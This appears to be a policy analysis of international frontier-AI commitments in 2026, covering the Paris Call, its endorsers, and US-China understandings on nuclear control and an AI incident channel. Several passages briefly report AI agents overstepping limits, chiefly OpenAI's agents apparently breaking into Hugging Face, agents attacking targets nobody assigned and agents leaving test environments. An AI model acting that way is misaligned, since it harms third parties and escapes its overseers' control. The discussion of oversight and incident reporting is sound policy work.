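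Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while those companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He thought that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

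Spielkamp is right that calling for an institution is no reason to leave existing law unused. But laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when an agent attacks a target nobody told it to attack. The EU also cannot punish conduct everywhere, and his remedy depends on an American government that prefers voluntary arrangements. National enforcement is faster than a treaty but would cover only the countries willing to enforce their laws.

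### What the Paris Call commits its endorsers to

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video. In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), he summed up the results as better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

The French title uses *sécurité*, which covers both "safety" and "security". The Élysée's English title uses both words, but some translations use only "security", a term governments had left undefined in New Delhi. The text addresses both deliberate misuse and loss of control, so the endorsers meant both safety and security.

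In the Paris Call, the endorsers themselves make promises, unlike in the September call. The table follows the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada and, for incidents, whistleblowers, shutdown and liability, ABC Color's account of the Élysée's communiqué.

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks |
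| Results | All endorsers | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Standards | All endorsers | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation |
| Incidents | All endorsers | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible loss of control, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation |
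| Whistleblowers | Governments | Plan secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks |
| Openness | Developers | Tell the public about capabilities, limits and known risks, and help qualified independent experts to evaluate models |
| Shutdown | Developers | Set up mechanisms to interrupt their systems |
| Liability | Policymakers | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |

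Companies here accept part of what the leaders had asked of them in September, most clearly on independent evaluation. Their promise to help experts evaluate a model could be stricter, because it does not require them to wait for the results before releasing the model.

The repository could be the most useful new element. It could hold methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Companies already file reports under the G7's Hiroshima code, but those mainly describe the companies' procedures. Shared test results would let a government without its own laboratory compare models. It makes sense to exclude sensitive findings, since a detailed test for biological weapons skills could help people trying to build such weapons. But companies also have a reason to call embarrassing results sensitive, and the endorsers have not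 named anyone to overrule them.

The effect of "strict compliance", which sounds like the firmest promise, depends on which standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments from them. In the EU, the AI Act already imposes duties on these companies for their most capable models, whether or not they endorsed anything in Paris. The promise therefore adds little unless more national authorities write standards.

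Finland, France and the Netherlands are EU members, but the Élysée's list of participants included no official EU representative. The dpa-AFX news report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* asked whether the initiative was bypassing the EU, which sets common rules in many areas. If a common evaluation framework did not fit the one EU officials already use, developers would face both.

### Warnings, shutdown and liability

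OpenAI and Hugging Face both endorsed the Paris Call. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A promise to warn others quickly would not have helped much, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had something to report. Early warning requires monitoring of agents as well as a contact for reporting incidents.

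The companies' promise on shutdown is more practical than the wish for an "off-switch" that participants discussed at Bletchley. BetaKit reported that the aim is to prevent "cascading systemic risks". But a company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people hold, and Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models. To deal with those models, the promise would have to cover the decision to publish weights.

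On liability, the policymakers promise only to clarify who is responsible. ABC Color reports that they want both to protect the people harmed and to give companies legal certainty. Those aims can conflict. A law could give companies certainty by making developers pay for all the damage their agents cause or by capping what they pay at a small sum, but the cap would protect victims less. No developer promised to accept liability.

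Libnanews (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. Without a deadline, a government that has done nothing can say it is still working on the framework, and it may be years before anyone can fairly say it has broken its promise.

Two versions of the text also differ on follow-up. In the version on the Élysée's website, the endorsers agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version does not include "verification". This may be only an editing error, and the word appears in a passage about what participants agreed was urgent, not in one of the commitments. But the discrepancy is unfortunate because verification is what governments have found hardest to agree on.

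### The companies and states behind the Paris Call

Ten companies and four civil-society organisations endorsed the Paris Call on the first day. The civil-society organisations were LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's research organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign policy institute).

| Company | Home country | Main business | Joined the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | General-purpose models | Yes |
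| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Image generation | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses | Yes |
| Domyn | Italy | Models for regulated industries such as finance | No |
| Hugging Face | United States | Hosting of models and software | No |
| Microsoft | United States | Software, cloud computing and its own models | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | General-purpose models | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | General-purpose models | Yes |
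| Sakana AI | Japan | AI research and models | No |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Video generation | No |

The list is more varied than the Seoul one but omits more of the frontier developers. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all the Chinese developers had not joined. OpenAI and Anthropic matter most, since they build some of the most capable models. The list also includes a company that makes synthetic presenters for training videos, which has few dangerous-capability tests to publish. Mistral AI did not publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which is a reason to wait for results before giving it credit for a new promise.

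According to ABC Color, the French presidency said that the declaration brought together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response for the first time. That is hard to accept as stated, because sixteen companies had made joint commitments in Seoul two and a half years earlier, and the Paris Call cites them. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Paris differed from Bletchley in the form of the agreement, since governments and companies both appear as endorsers of one text with promises for each. At Bletchley, the British chair wrote up what they had agreed about testing.

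Macron also overstated the support when he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the United States took part but were not among the first endorsers. Libnanews reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wanted to make AI a top priority of the British G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Both governments seemed ready to cooperate on testing, and it isn't clear why they weren't among the first endorsers.

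More states soon joined. Gill gave figures of 17 states and 10 developers before the Bridgetown summit, and by 23 November the totals were 18 leaders and 11 developers. The number of states had roughly tripled in two weeks, while the number of companies had barely changed. Adding developers would do more for safety, since they make the most concrete promises in the text.

The Paris Call passes the subject and promise tests, and its promises are more useful than those made at Bletchley, but it fails the reach test on both readings. The original six states have less than 2% of the world's population. If companies' home countries count, as they do for the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call covers the American side only partly and the Chinese side not at all.

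### The American and Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons

The United States and China reached their first understanding on limits to AI in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, two months before Biden left office. The two presidents affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the two match closely on this point.

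The understanding covers only the decision to fire, not the software that warns of incoming missiles or recommends a response. An officer with a few minutes to decide may have little other information, so a human could formally keep control and still do whatever the software recommended. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see how people use such software.

The understanding also isn't really about frontier AI, so it fails the subject test, though it is valuable for nuclear safety. Connecting a fairly simple program to a launch system would go against it, but a company could release a civilian model that helped terrorists without affecting it. Both sides "affirmed" a need, which expresses a belief, but the sentence can reasonably be read as a statement of what each will do, because only these two governments control the weapons in question.

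### The incident channel of September 2026

The next understanding, between the United States and China, dealt more directly with frontier AI safety. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

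The Chinese account differs from the American one. China's statement of 26 September refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In the American account, the two sides agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China said only that it valued the United States' use of the term, which does not commit China to anything.

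The dialogue's name affects whether it passes the subject test. A dialogue on superintelligence would cover the most capable models, whereas one on AI could focus on trade in chips or on labelling fake videos. The American title is weaker evidence of a focus on the most capable models than it appears, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An incident channel is more likely to pass the test, since the incidents that worried people that summer involved frontier agents.

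The only written record appears to be two separate national statements, which leaves basic questions open, such as which incidents the governments should report to each other. If an American company's agents reached a server in Shanghai, Chinese officials would want to know at once. If the agents attacked another American company, as happened in July, US officials might see no reason to tell China. The two governments would also need to decide whether to report near misses.

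In 1971, American and Soviet negotiators dealt with a similar problem more precisely by agreeing that each side would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Officials on both sides could look up what they had to report. A comparable list for AI might include an AI agent leaving its test environment, the theft of a frontier model's weights, and an unauthorised attack on foreign infrastructure.

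It isn't publicly known whether anyone has used the new channel, or whether the exchange planned for November took place. Even with a channel in place, a government may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could develop faster than that one did, and officials may be least willing to talk when they suspect that what the other side calls an accident was deliberate.

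### Trump's position, Shenzhen and Miami

Trump's readiness to set up a safety channel contrasts with his other statements that month. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). At the UN he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, but within days he had agreed with Xi on a joint arrangement for AI incidents.

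These positions are consistent if Trump objects to outside authority rather than to cooperation itself. He can direct or abandon a channel between two governments, and no committee of other countries can use it to judge American companies. If so, he would probably resist letting a third party check what the two sides report, even though this would make the channel more valuable.

China has spent years calling for AI governance open to every country, and in November it criticised a US-led technology grouping as closed and exclusive. A deal with Washington alone would invite the same criticism of China. Chinese diplomats could answer that the two powers are only reducing a danger they create, but developing countries might still ask why they were not told about the deal beforehand.

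The leaders had another opportunity in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a "symbolic" peace declaration there but made no arms control deal, according to a headline carried by Head Topics. That gives little reason to expect precise promises on AI from the same meeting. Gill didn't mention any such promises when he described the growing support for controls on frontier AI a few days later. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because he didn't mention the September channel either.

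At the start of December, the September announcements were the latest known understanding between the United States and China on AI incidents. Trump is due to host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Both governments accepted the G20's AI principles in 2019, so they have agreed on AI in that forum before.

### Whether two states can make a global commitment

A strong commitment by the United States and China would affect frontier AI more than one by any 30 other governments. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, and each government can order its own companies to test a model, delay it or report if it escapes. The other states in the September call can mostly only ask those companies to take such steps.

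An agreement between the United States and China would also address developers' most common excuse, that they might fall behind their competitors. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause partly because careful companies might fall behind careless ones. American officials who resist regulation often make the same argument about China. If both governments held their companies to the same limit, the fear of losing to the other country would be a weaker excuse, though companies would still compete within each country.

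Small groups can also negotiate faster. After years of wider talks had failed, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They then opened it to other states, and more than 100 joined. The treaty was worth joining because the states that did most of the testing had already agreed to it. But it did not bring in every state whose conduct mattered, since France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere.

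The objection to an agreement between only the United States and China is that it would be unfair to everyone else, who would bear the risk without a say. Gill told reporters before the Bridgetown summit that models may come from a few places but the risks can travel anywhere. An attack by an American or Chinese agent can harm a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago, and the hospital in Nairobi probably has less help available. Leaving other countries out would also affect what terms the two powers write.

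A small group of states would tend to deal with the dangers its members pose to each other. For example, the United States and China might both be satisfied with a rule against attacks on their own infrastructure, which would leave other countries exposed. They might also choose limits that protect their own companies, such as restricting who may buy advanced chips while their leading developers continue as before. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether such limits were meant to improve safety or to keep the two countries ahead.

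Other states' participation can improve a text. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose articles did not require the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for such a duty, which a deal that excluded them would have lacked. It became Article VI, which critics of the nuclear powers still cite.

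An agreement that relies on its members being ahead in 2026 would also cover less each year unless others joined, because any given capability gets cheaper over time.

Two-party agreements are also easy to end, because either party can do so by withdrawing. The treaty between the United States and Russia on intermediate-range missiles ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. When a member leaves a wider agreement, the other members' promises stay in place. An informal understanding between two presidents is even weaker than a two-party treaty, since either president can let it lapse without announcing it.

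The argument for starting with the United States and China is convincing. They could make a commitment that is global on the narrower reading, and waiting for all 193 UN members to agree before limiting two of them would be poor safety policy. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to stop there. The other 191 members have a fair claim to a warning when something escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory, even without a veto over those laboratories. As the two governments have described it, the September channel runs only between them.
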